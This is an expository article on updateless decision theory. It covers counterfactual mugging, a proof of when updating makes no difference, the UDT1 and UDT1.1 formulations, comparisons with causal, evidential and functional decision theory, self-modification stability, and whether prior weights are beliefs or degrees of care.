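# Updateless decision theory when value hypotheses do not depend on which world is actual

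## How updateless decision theory chooses

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent identifies the complete plan that looked best before it had learned anything, then does what that plan prescribes for its current situation, even if another action looks better given what it has since learned. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong, proposed the idea in response to paradoxes that trouble older theories. For most everyday decisions, planning in advance and choosing on the spot lead to the same action. They differ in a narrow class of cases, and it matters a good deal whether an agent that is unsure what is valuable falls into that class.

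### Worlds, policies and the prior

A grower hears the evening forecast and has to decide whether to cover her seedlings for the night. A world is a way things could be that, together with the agent's way of acting, settles everything that happens. Four worlds matter to her, since frost may or may not come and the forecast may or may not announce it. Her observation is what she learns before acting, which here is the forecast. Her possible actions are to cover the seedlings or leave them open.

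A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Cover on a frost forecast, leave open on a mild one" and "always cover" are both policies, and two observations with two actions allow four in total. The prior is the set of weights, adding up to one, that the agent gives to the worlds before any observation. These weights are naturally read as probabilities, though some writers on UDT read them as degrees of care. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and a policy's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the worlds, weighted by the prior.

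An updateful agent drops the worlds that its observation rules out, rescales the weights of the rest to sum to one, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the new weights. An updateless agent chooses a policy by the original prior and sticks to it. It still responds to what it observes, because a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but it never changes the weights it uses to judge policies.

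The two best-known decision theories are updateful in their usual form, meaning that the agent updates on its observations before it chooses. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by the utility the agent would expect on learning that it takes that action. Causal decision theory ranks an action by its effects, holding fixed everything the action does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) criticize both theories on several counts in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, but the relevant feature here is the updating they share.

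### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case against that habit comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails, and must decide whether to pay.

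Judged from the prior, the two worlds have weight 0.5 each, and a policy of paying when asked is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing is worth $0, since no money changes hands in either world, so an updateless agent pays. An updateful agent has learned that the coin landed tails, so it gives the heads world zero weight and no longer counts the $10,000. It refuses because paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Causal and evidential reasoners agree on this, because paying causes only the loss of $100 and, once the coin is known to be tails, is evidence only of that loss.

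Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The deal will never be repeated, so a reputation for paying is useless. The coin is deterministic, so the agent can't justify paying by appealing to a parallel copy that collects the prize. The agent also had no chance to commit itself beforehand. If an updateful agent had known of the game in advance, it would gladly have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it kept the $100. It prefers the policy of paying before the toss but abandons that policy afterward, even though its preferences have not changed and it has learned nothing it had not already allowed for. An updateless agent keeps to the policy and pays, as it would if it had signed the contract.

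Both agents calculate correctly, but they disagree about which weights should govern the choice. Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing policies because an agent that does so can always choose the policy that imitates updating, whereas an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. This is correct, so the updateless agent never does worse as judged by the prior. But the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the prior is out of date once the coin has landed, because by the updated weights the payer has given up $100 for nothing. It shows what an agent loses by updating, but not why the prior is the right standard for judging the choice.

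An updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its prior. One reader of Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, No-mega with prior weight p and Omega with weight 1 − p. Paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × 4,950 and refusing is worth p × 10,000, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. An agent with a higher p refuses even after meeting Omega, because an updateless calculation still counts the No-mega worlds. The usual reply is that nobody has reason to give No-mega a weight anywhere near a third, which is also a claim about the prior.

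### A card game with no Omega in it

Some readers suspect a trick when an example relies on a perfect predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure. Alice and Bob play once. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars either way. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he does best to state his honest belief. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

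Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob states p = 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows, so an updateful Alice shows it. But Bob can work out that she would. When the card is High and Alice keeps quiet, he infers from her silence that it is High, states p = 1, and she loses a dollar. Always showing Low therefore costs her an average of 50¢ over the two cards. If she never shows a card, Bob learns nothing from her silence, states p = ½ each time, and she loses 25¢ with either card.

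Two policies remain. If Alice always shows her card, or if she shows only High cards, Bob again knows the card every time, and her expected loss is 50¢, the same as when she shows only Low cards. Her expected loss falls to 25¢ only if she never shows her card.

Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the payoffs support this. Once Alice sees a Low card, staying silent costs her 25¢ and gains her nothing. Before the deal, a policy of silence has a cost of 25¢ if the card is Low and a saving of 75¢ if it is High. The policy lets her keep a High card secret, which she can do only if she also stays silent when she has nothing to hide. This requires only that Bob understand Alice moderately well, as people who deal with one another often do.

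### The rule as a formula

Write P(w) for the prior weight of world w, and U(w, π) for the utility that results in world w when the agent's policy is π. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds, and the updateless rule is to choose the policy π with the highest V(π). Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule as a prior expectation conditional on the agent's having that policy. This is the version known as UDT1.1; Dai's original UDT1 picked the action for each observation separately.

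In the formula, U takes the whole policy as an argument, not just the action that the policy prescribes in w. In counterfactual mugging, nobody asks for money in the heads world, but U(heads, π) is 10,000 if π prescribes paying on tails and 0 if it doesn't. In the card game, Alice's loss with a High card depends on what she would have done with a Low one.

Calculating U(w, π) for a policy the agent will not adopt requires knowing what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein find no satisfactory general account of that. Demski and Garrabrant add that the rule makes sense only if the earlier standpoint already accounts for every situation the agent may meet, which is a demanding requirement for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Neither difficulty affects the examples here, because their worlds and payoffs are stipulated.

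### When updating makes no difference

Deciding about seedlings provably does not require UDT. Suppose that each world w presents the agent with one observation, o(w), and one decision, and that neither the observation nor the weight of the world depends on the agent's policy. Suppose also that the utility counted in each world depends only on what the agent does in that world, so that U(w, π) equals u(w, π(o(w))) for some function u of a world and an action. Then the best policy can be found by choosing an action for each observation separately, and it prescribes what an updateful agent would do.

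To prove it, sort the worlds into groups by the observation they present. The value of a policy becomes

V(π) = Σ_o [ Σ_{w : o(w) = o} P(w) · u(w, π(o)) ].

Each bracket depends on the policy only through π(o), the action it prescribes for that one observation, so changing that action leaves the other brackets unchanged. A policy can combine any action for one observation with any action for another, so the total is maximized exactly when every bracket is maximized. This proves the first half.

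For the second half, let P(o) be the total prior weight of the worlds that present observation o. After observing o, an updateful agent gives each of those worlds the weight P(w) / P(o) and gives all others zero. The bracket for o is therefore P(o) times the expected utility that the updateful agent calculates for the action π(o). P(o) is a positive number and is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so multiplying by it cannot alter the ranking of actions. Both agents have the same best action for every observation. (If two actions tie, they tie for both agents, and an observation with prior weight zero contributes nothing to V.)

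Allowing only one decision per world keeps the proof short. The agreement also holds for several decisions in sequence if the agent remembers its earlier observations and actions and reasons backwards from the last decision.

To illustrate the result, suppose the grower's prior is 0.3 for frost with a frost forecast, 0.1 for no frost with a frost forecast, 0.1 for frost with a mild forecast and 0.5 for no frost with a mild forecast. Uncovered seedlings are worth 10 without frost and 0 with it. Covered seedlings are worth 6 either way, because the covers slow their growth a little.

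In the bracket for the frost forecast, covering contributes 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and leaving open contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1. In the bracket for the mild forecast, covering contributes 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and leaving open contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. The best policy is to cover on a frost forecast and leave open on a mild one, for a total of 7.4. An updateful grower acts the same way, but she calculates the expected value of each action after hearing the forecast. On a frost forecast, she puts the chance of frost at 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, so covering is worth 6, leaving open is worth 2.5, and she covers. On a mild forecast, she puts the chance of frost at one in six, so covering is still worth 6, leaving open is worth about 8.3, and she leaves the seedlings open.

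One world's payoff can also depend on the action taken in another. Suppose an Omega-like buyer calls only when the forecast is mild, and adds 5 to the grower's utility if it predicts that she would have left the seedlings open had the forecast been frost. Mild forecasts have a total weight of 0.6, so the buyer adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the value of any policy that leaves the seedlings open when the forecast is frost.

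| Policy | Value without the buyer | Value with the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cover on a frost forecast, leave open on a mild one | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Always cover | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always leave open | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Leave open on a frost forecast, cover on a mild one | 4.6 | 7.6 |

The updateless grower now leaves her seedlings uncovered every night. The updateful grower still covers them when frost is forecast, because the forecast has ruled out the worlds in which the buyer pays. She ends up with 7.4 instead of the 9 she could have had.

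With weights and observations fixed in this way, the two kinds of agent can choose differently only if the payoff in some world depends on an action taken in another. Even then, they may choose the same action. If Omega's prize were $50 instead of $10,000, a policy of paying would have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −$25, and both agents would refuse to pay.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) contains an older, less formal version of the theorem, in which worlds where the agent has different information "only add a constant term" to the sum, so the agent can ignore them when it chooses. In a comment on the post, Vladimir_M explained this by treating the agent as a procedure that takes its observation as input. The procedure's output on a given input can affect only worlds in which something runs it on that input, and this restriction takes the place of updating.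 cousin_it agreed with this reading. The restriction also explains why counterfactual mugging is different. If Omega predicts by running the agent's procedure on the input "tails", the heads world also contains a run on that input, so its term in the sum is no longer constant.

The assumption that policies do not affect observations is also needed. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and who releases it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. An updateful agent that finds the virus released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent with a policy of refusing never sees the virus. The policy determines whether the observation occurs, so worlds cannot be sorted by observation independently of the policy. Demski and colleagues give a condition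 that covers both kinds of failure. Under it, the agent behaves updatefully in one branch of possibility when its choice there has a negligible effect on the other branches' expected utility and on the branches' probabilities.

They also give an example to correct the common misunderstanding that an updateless agent ignores evidence. In this variant of counterfactual mugging, the stakes are $10 and $100, and Omega uses a coin whose bias it has drawn uniformly at random. The agent watches some demonstration tosses before the toss that counts. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses. A policy of paying after a given demonstration then earns the $100 only in worlds with that demonstration, so the best policy is to estimate the bias from the tosses and pay if the chance of losing is below 10/11. If ten demonstration tosses all land on the losing side,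 that chance is 11/12, and the updateless agent keeps its $10.

In the other version, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, summed over every demonstration it might have seen. Each extra percentage point of that chance is worth 50¢ in expectation and costs at most 10¢, so the agent should pay after any demonstration, even ten losing tosses. The evidence is the same in both versions, so whether the agent should act on it depends on which worlds' payoffs its choice affects.

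In all these cases, U(w, π) depends on actions in other worlds because someone predicts the agent, whether Omega, Bob or a blackmailer. The proof doesn't require the dependence to arise this way. It can also come from what the agent values. If a grower cared, on a mild night, how her seedlings would have fared under a frost forecast, her utility function would break the condition even if no one predicted her.

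## The main formulations of the theory

The rule V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π) assumes a number U(w, π) for every world and policy. Writers on UDT disagree about how an agent should arrive at that number, and they have also changed their minds about what the agent should compare. UDT1 compares actions and UDT1.1 compares policies, and the two can recommend different actions even though neither updates.

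### UDT1: the best output for the input received

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), restated both versions, leaving out almost all the motivation. The agent has a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, each representing a world, and its own algorithm may run as part of any of them. Each program produces an execution history, a record of everything that happened when it ran. The agent receives an input X (an observation) and returns an output Y (an action). A utility function U assigns a number to a whole list of histories E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, one for each program.

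The last component is a module M, which Dai called a mathematical intuition. Given an input X, an output Y and a list of histories E, it returns the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each X and Y, these probabilities sum to one over all E.

When an input X arrives, the algorithm goes through its possible outputs one at a time. For each it computes

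EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

and it returns the output with the highest total. The input never removes a program from the list. It only tells M which call to the algorithm is in question, and U goes on counting every program, including those in which nothing like X was ever observed.

No prior over worlds appears in this formula. M is uncertain only about how a fixed list of programs will run, and the weights on worlds are inside U. *Towards a New Decision Theory* explains how they come to be there. If what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over programs and a separate utility for each program's history are enough to represent its preferences:

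U(E) = Σ_i p_i · u_i(E_i).

Substituting this into EU_X(Y) gives the weighted average of the earlier rule, with p_i as the prior weight of world i, except that the agent varies a single action instead of a policy. Dai's general form is broader because it lets U value the list of histories as a whole. UDT therefore allowed from the start for an agent that values an outcome in one world more or less because of an outcome in another.

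### Copies that must disagree

In 2010, Dai found a case that UDT1 does not reliably solve. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must choose option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Copy 1 runs UDT1 on the input "1". To value its two possible outputs, A and B, it needs M's estimate of what the algorithm returns on the input "2". If M predicts that the copies' outputs match, since the same algorithm produces both, A and B are each worth $0. If M predicts instead that the outputs always differ, each is worth $10. The two options tie either way. If each copy breaks the tie by tossing a coin, their outputs differ half the time and they average $5. If each picks the alphabetically first option, both return A and get nothing.

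Treating the copies as independent doesn't help. Let q be the probability that the other copy returns A. Then A is worth 10(1 − q) and B is worth 10q. If both copies start with q = 0.6, both return B.

UDT1 can succeed if M happens to make copy 1 confident that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 confident that copy 1 will return A. They then collect their $10 each. But in that case whoever built M has already solved the coordination problem, without any help from the decision rule.

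UDT1.1 changes what the agent maximizes. The algorithm sets its input aside and considers every map f from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy. M now takes a map and a list of histories, and gives the probability of those histories if the algorithm implemented that map. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

finds the best map f*, and only then looks up its input and returns f*(X). The calculation does not depend on the input, so, as McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it.

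The two copies can choose among four maps. Returning A on both inputs or B on both is worth $0, and the two mixed maps are worth $10 to each copy. The mixed maps still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same calculation and break ties in the same way. Both therefore choose the same map, say A for input 1 and B for input 2, and each returns the output for its own input.

Demski and colleagues describe a case in which UDT1 can fail without a tie. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If g is the probability that the agent presses green in the other round, green is worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so a UDT1 agent presses red whenever g is below a third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore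 do so both times, confirming its expectation. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four policies and presses green. A UDT1 agent would also press green if the rounds looked identical, because one output would then determine both presses.

The same failure can occur across worlds. In an example from LessWrong's article *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent that expects its counterpart to take $10 takes $10 as well.

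The repair takes a lot of computation. With two actions and 10 possible observations there are 1,024 policies, and with 30 observations there are more than a billion. Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic that a powerful agent would fix every response in one large computation, so they mostly work with the older rule.

### Separating updatelessness from causation

Soares and Fallenstein take UDT to combine two ideas. One is policy selection, which means choosing among policies instead of actions, and which they trace to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994. Causal decision theory can adopt it without changing its view of what causes what, and a causal agent that chooses policies refuses the blackmailer with the computer virus. Such an agent still fails in a variant they call retro blackmail, where the blackmailer bases the prediction on a copy of the agent's original source code. The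 agent can rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides whether to act, but it sees no point in doing so, because the policy it chooses now cannot affect what the old copy would do. It therefore ends up paying.

The other idea addresses this by having the agent ask what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. A prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents shows the difference. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A causal agent holds fixed some probability p that its twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects whatever p is. An agent that varies the output of the shared algorithm compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares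 developed, uses this reasoning. An FDT agent chooses the output it would like every instance of its decision function to give.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two ideas using causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. An agent can condition on a variable, treating its value as evidence, or intervene on it, setting its value from outside and ignoring its usual causes. A mechanised graph adds a node for whatever produces each variable. For the decision, that node is the agent's decision rule, or policy. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on the rule, so the graph has a path from the rule to the forecast.

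Two independent choices now define a decision theory. The first is whether the theory is updateful, meaning it compares actions and conditions on what the agent has observed, or updateless, meaning it compares rules and does not condition on observations. The second is how it evaluates each action or rule. An evidential theory conditions on it, a causal theory intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a graph whose arrows also represent logical consequences, so changing an algorithm changes every copy of it.

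MacDermott and colleagues tested the six combinations on the twin dilemma and on Transparent Newcomb. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees two open boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise, it is empty.

| Theory | What the agent varies | What it conditions on | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
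|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Action, by conditioning | Observations | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| Causal | Action, by physical intervention | Observations | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Updateful functional | Action, by logical intervention | Observations | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless evidential | Rule, by conditioning | No observations | Takes one box | Cooperates |
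| Updateless causal | Rule, by physical intervention | No observations | Takes one box | Defects |
| Functional (FDT) | Rule, by logical intervention | No observations | Takes one box | Cooperates |

In Transparent Newcomb, only updatelessness matters. Agents that take both boxes average $11,000, and agents whose rule is to take one box average $990,010, whichever notion of causation they use. In the twin dilemma there is nothing to observe, so updatelessness makes no difference and the choice depends on the agent's notion of causation.

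An updateless agent must compare rules and also evaluate them without conditioning on what it has seen. If it compares rules but still conditions on seeing the full box, it treats the million as certain under every rule, so it takes both boxes. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

UDT's own place in the table is less clear. According to LessWrong, UDT treats consequences evidentially, and Soares has reported that Dai hopes to derive consequences from conditioning under logical uncertainty and does not endorse FDT's causal graphs. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify UDT as functional, though they grant that the comparison is hard without a formal definition of either theory. They also simplify FDT, which, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, varies only the output for the current observation, as UDT1 does, and not the entire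 rule.

### Whether an updating agent can reach the same policy

A causal agent might behave like an updateless one if it were unsure where it is. Newcomb's original problem has the same payoffs, but the second box is opaque. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent facing the boxes may be the simulation. Taking one box causes the million to appear if the agent is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if it is the real agent. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, causal reasoning favors taking one box by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

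Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked how far this trick extends. They tried to reproduce the policy with the highest expected utility before any observation, where expected utility is conditional on the policy. Their rule for assigning credence, Generalised Thirding, makes the probability of being in a given position proportional to the number of times the agent can expect to occupy it. If the predictor simulates the agent only when a coin lands tails, and fills the box at random when it lands heads, there are three positions: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. Each has an expected count of one half, so each gets a credence of one third.

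In the general setting, other parts of the world, called dependants, follow policies that are functions of the agent's own policy. Simulations can model the problem exactly only if each function is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients. If the functions are continuous, a series of simulation models can come ever closer to the real problem. If they are differentiable, a further generalization of Thirding needs no simulations. The agent weights each dependant by how strongly the dependant's policy responds to small changes in the agent's.

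Under this last theory, the causal agent can settle on a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its prior expected utility. The best policy always meets this condition, but others may too. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who makes her choice twice, with her memory erased in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being a simulation.

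Three policies are then stable for her. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best available, worth about 2.19 by the prior. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy she has. Cooper and colleagues have thus shown only that the updating agent is permitted to follow the best policy, not that it will.

Their positive results also assume that the dependants randomize independently each time they act. Neither this assumption nor continuity can simply be dropped. If the functions may be discontinuous, there is a problem whose only optimal policy a causal agent cannot reach under any reasonable theory of where it is. "Reasonable" here means that the theory assigns some credence to being an exact copy that has a chance of existing, reflects the fact that the copy's action follows the agent's, and assigns no credence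 to positions that cannot occur.

The method also requires something in the world that responds to the agent's policy. If one world's payoff depends on an action in another only because the agent cares about both, there is no simulation that the agent could suspect itself of being.

### Whether an updateless agent keeps its rule

An agent that follows Dai's theory should be stable, in that it should have no reason to rewrite its own decision rule. It already acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it should have no use for commitments. After finding no published proof of this, Demski and colleagues set out to prove it in 2025. They present their results as sketches.

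The short proof for UDT1.1 assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. By fairness the two are equally good, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy that does not self-modify. The theorem does not rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent between the two.

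Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because a single maximization fixes every choice in advance and leaves no later self to trust. They would like a proof in which the agent trusts choices that it cannot yet predict. UDT1 suits that aim better because it makes each choice when the occasion arises, but the red and green buttons show why a UDT1 agent might want to rewrite itself. Their first theorem for UDT1 excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when considered separately. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

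Their second theorem for UDT1 relies on five narrower assumptions.

- A self-modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
- It is worth exactly as much as pretending to make the change while already having the new response.
- The agent knows that its actions come from UDT1's rule, though not which actions they will be.
- The best response to one observation stays best when the agent also responds to another observation in the best way.
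- The agent expects a response that it will choose by maximizing to be worth at least as much as the best one it can name now.

The last of these conditions is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations without contradiction, which is itself a hard problem. So UDT1.1 is stable almost by definition, while UDT1's stability depends on conditions that a real agent might well not meet.

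### What follows "if the agent returned this"

None of these formulations specifies how to work out what would follow from an output that the algorithm does not in fact return. McAllister's M is only a placeholder for the answer, and his note leaves open whether M can read the source code of the world programs.

Conditioning, the obvious candidate, can go wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and that would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on its taking the better action, its hardware is probably damaged, so the better action looks bad. Intervening on the algorithm would avoid this, but nobody knows in general how to draw a graph of logical consequences or how a change should spread through it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that no one can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT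 agent would learn what it needs to know. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probably adequate substitute, since one can estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents. That may be right for most purposes, though it is hard to see how it would help in the cosmic-ray case.

An agent with limited computing power also needs prior probabilities for mathematical facts that it has not yet worked out, including facts about its own outputs. Demski and colleagues observe that when such an agent has barely begun to think, these probabilities can be almost anything. Continuing to act on them is then much less attractive than in the textbook cases, where the prior is about a fair coin toss.

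From here on, UDT means UDT1.1. This version suits the case where an agent can observe which account of value is true and must decide what to do for each answer, because several proposals for that case, including Geometric UDT, rank complete policies. The open question about M matters little there, because no one predicts the agent and the description of the case specifies what each policy produces in each world. The result then depends on the utilities and the weights P(w). McAllister's version puts those weights inside the utility function, where they look more like part of what the agent wants than like beliefs.

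## Whether the weights on worlds are beliefs or degrees of care

In the rule V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π), the weight of a world and the utility of what happens there affect the agent's choices only through their product. Doubling a world's weight while halving its utilities doesn't change what the agent does. If an agent never updates, this makes it hard to say which part of the product is belief and which is preference.

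### Trading weight against utility

Take two agents who face counterfactual mugging. Ann gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility to her in either world. Ben gives heads 2/3 and tails 1/3, but a dollar in the heads world is worth only half a unit to him. Their values for a policy of paying are

Ann: 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950
Ben: 2/3 × 5,000 − 1/3 × 100 = 3,300.

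Refusing is worth 0 to both, so both pay. Each term in Ben's total is two-thirds of the matching term in Ann's, so his total is two-thirds of hers whatever the prize and price. No offer that depends on this coin can make them act differently from each other, although Ann seems to think the coin is fair and Ben seems to think heads is twice as likely as tails.

The same trade works for any number of worlds. Each world's weight can be multiplied by a positive number c(w) if the world's utilities are divided by c(w). The new weights add up to C = Σ_w P(w) · c(w), and dividing them by C makes them add up to 1. These changes divide every policy's value by C, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant to all the utilities within one world does not affect the ranking either. McAllister's version of UDT, which puts the weights inside the utility function, is one use of this freedom.

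Ann and Ben would also act alike if both updated, since an updateful agent sums the same products of weight and utility. But an updateful agent's weights change when it observes something, and its utilities do not. That is a reason to call the weights beliefs, because beliefs are what evidence is supposed to change. An updateless agent never changes either number, so nothing in its behavior shows that one of them is a belief.

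Offering bets, the usual way to find out what someone believes, doesn't isolate belief, and *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi 2026) explains why. Suppose a person thinks hyperinflation is 20% likely and would cut a dollar's value to a tenth of what it is now. A bet that pays ten dollars if hyperinflation happens is worth 0.2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.2 to her, and a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't is worth 0.8. She takes the second bet, and the odds at which she would be indifferent imply that hyperinflation has a probability of about 2.4%.

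Matolcsi considers bets with a stake whose value should not vary from world to world, a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. He thinks this works well enough for questions about rain or inflation. It fails for questions such as how many alien civilizations exist, because one more happy planet may matter less in a universe that already has a lot of life.

Even a bet for chocolate can fail to measure belief separately from value. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug erases each waking from her memory. At every waking she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p, drawn independently each time. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much to her as one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she is indifferent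 at about p = 0.382. The coin and her evidence are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she thinks a repeated experience is worth.

### What the weights could stand for

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009) considers four readings of the weights. In the mainstream reading, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real, and that we would have to be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. Dai also argues that we have no basis for the weights, because we know nothing about the process that made one world real.

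If all possible worlds are real, the weights could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. An agent that has observed nothing has no reason to favor any world, so the weights ought to be equal. But if there is one world for every whole number, equal weights can't add up to one, because their sum is either zero or infinite. Or perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and a world's weight is its amount of "reality fluid". Dai finds the distribution of this fluid as arbitrary and unknowable as the choice of a single real world.

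The remaining reading is that all worlds are real and a world's weight is how much the agent cares about what happens in it. These weights form a caring measure. They too are arbitrary, but Dai suggests that this may be less of a problem, since people may have arbitrary values. He also mentions a drawback, which is that this reading adds another hard problem to those already labeled "values", and nobody may ever solve them all.

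Arbitrariness worries Dai because a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, and it seems impossible to write one down without putting some information in. A popular formal prior treats the history of the world as the output of a computer program and favors short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Matolcsi points out that in some language, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room make a very short program. Different languages lead to the same predictions given unlimited evidence, but someone wondering whether to open the door has only a limited amount. According to Dai, evolution doesn't supply the prior either. If our inborn expectations are trustworthy, that is because natural selection worked roughly like a long course of updating, which needs a prior of its own. He leans toward interpreting the weights as degrees of care, because arbitrariness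 is less of a problem under that interpretation than under the others.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, had already reached a similar view through physics. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of a dividing universe. An agent who knows this has nothing to be uncertain about, since she will have a successor in each branch. Greaves argues that she can still use decision theory by treating the "probabilities" as how much she cares about each of her future branches. The reasons for caring about a single future are equally reasons for caring about several.

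But Greaves also thinks giving up uncertainty undermines an axiom in the leading attempt to derive the standard quantum weights. She accepts those weights as something close to a basic principle of rational action. Physics provides a number for each of her branches, and each branch contains a continuation of the agent. The worlds in a UDT prior, by contrast, need not be connected to the agent, and no physical theory ranks them. Her argument shows that weights make sense without uncertainty, but it gives little help in choosing them.

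### Objections to the caring measure

If weights are a matter of taste, nothing seems to stop someone from caring only about worlds where everything turns out well. A reader of Dai's post proposed such a "wishful thinking" prior, and a commenter on *Terminal and instrumental beliefs* asks whether caring only about universes with a God would amount to being certain that God exists. Someone replied to the first reader by asking whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real. If he would go on much as before, he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds.

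That is plausible as a description of people, but it doesn't show that an agent who did buy the tickets would be making a mistake. On the caring reading, the agent makes no mistake, because it has done well by its own weights. Anyone who feels that such an agent is wrong about the facts has a reason to keep the word "belief".

Another reader asked what role observed frequencies play if the weights are degrees of care. An updateless policy can still depend on the record, such as coins having landed heads about half the time. But the worlds that contain this record include some where coins go on as before and some where they start landing heads every time. The record fits both kinds equally well, so the agent needs weights that already favor the first kind. This is the problem of induction, and it is just as hard if the weights are beliefs.

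A harder case in the same discussion is an altruist who sees tails and still cares about the heads worlds. She is surely almost certain that the coin landed tails in her own world, and this certainty can't be a degree of care, so she does seem to need two separate quantities, one for belief and one for care. Separating them helps make sense of the agent that pays Omega. That agent knows the coin landed tails, so a weight of 0.5 on heads would be absurd as its current belief about which world it is in, but as a degree of care the weight is consistent with everything it knows. The argument about paying then becomes an argument about whether the agent cares what it would have received in a world that isn't its own, and decision theory can't make it care.

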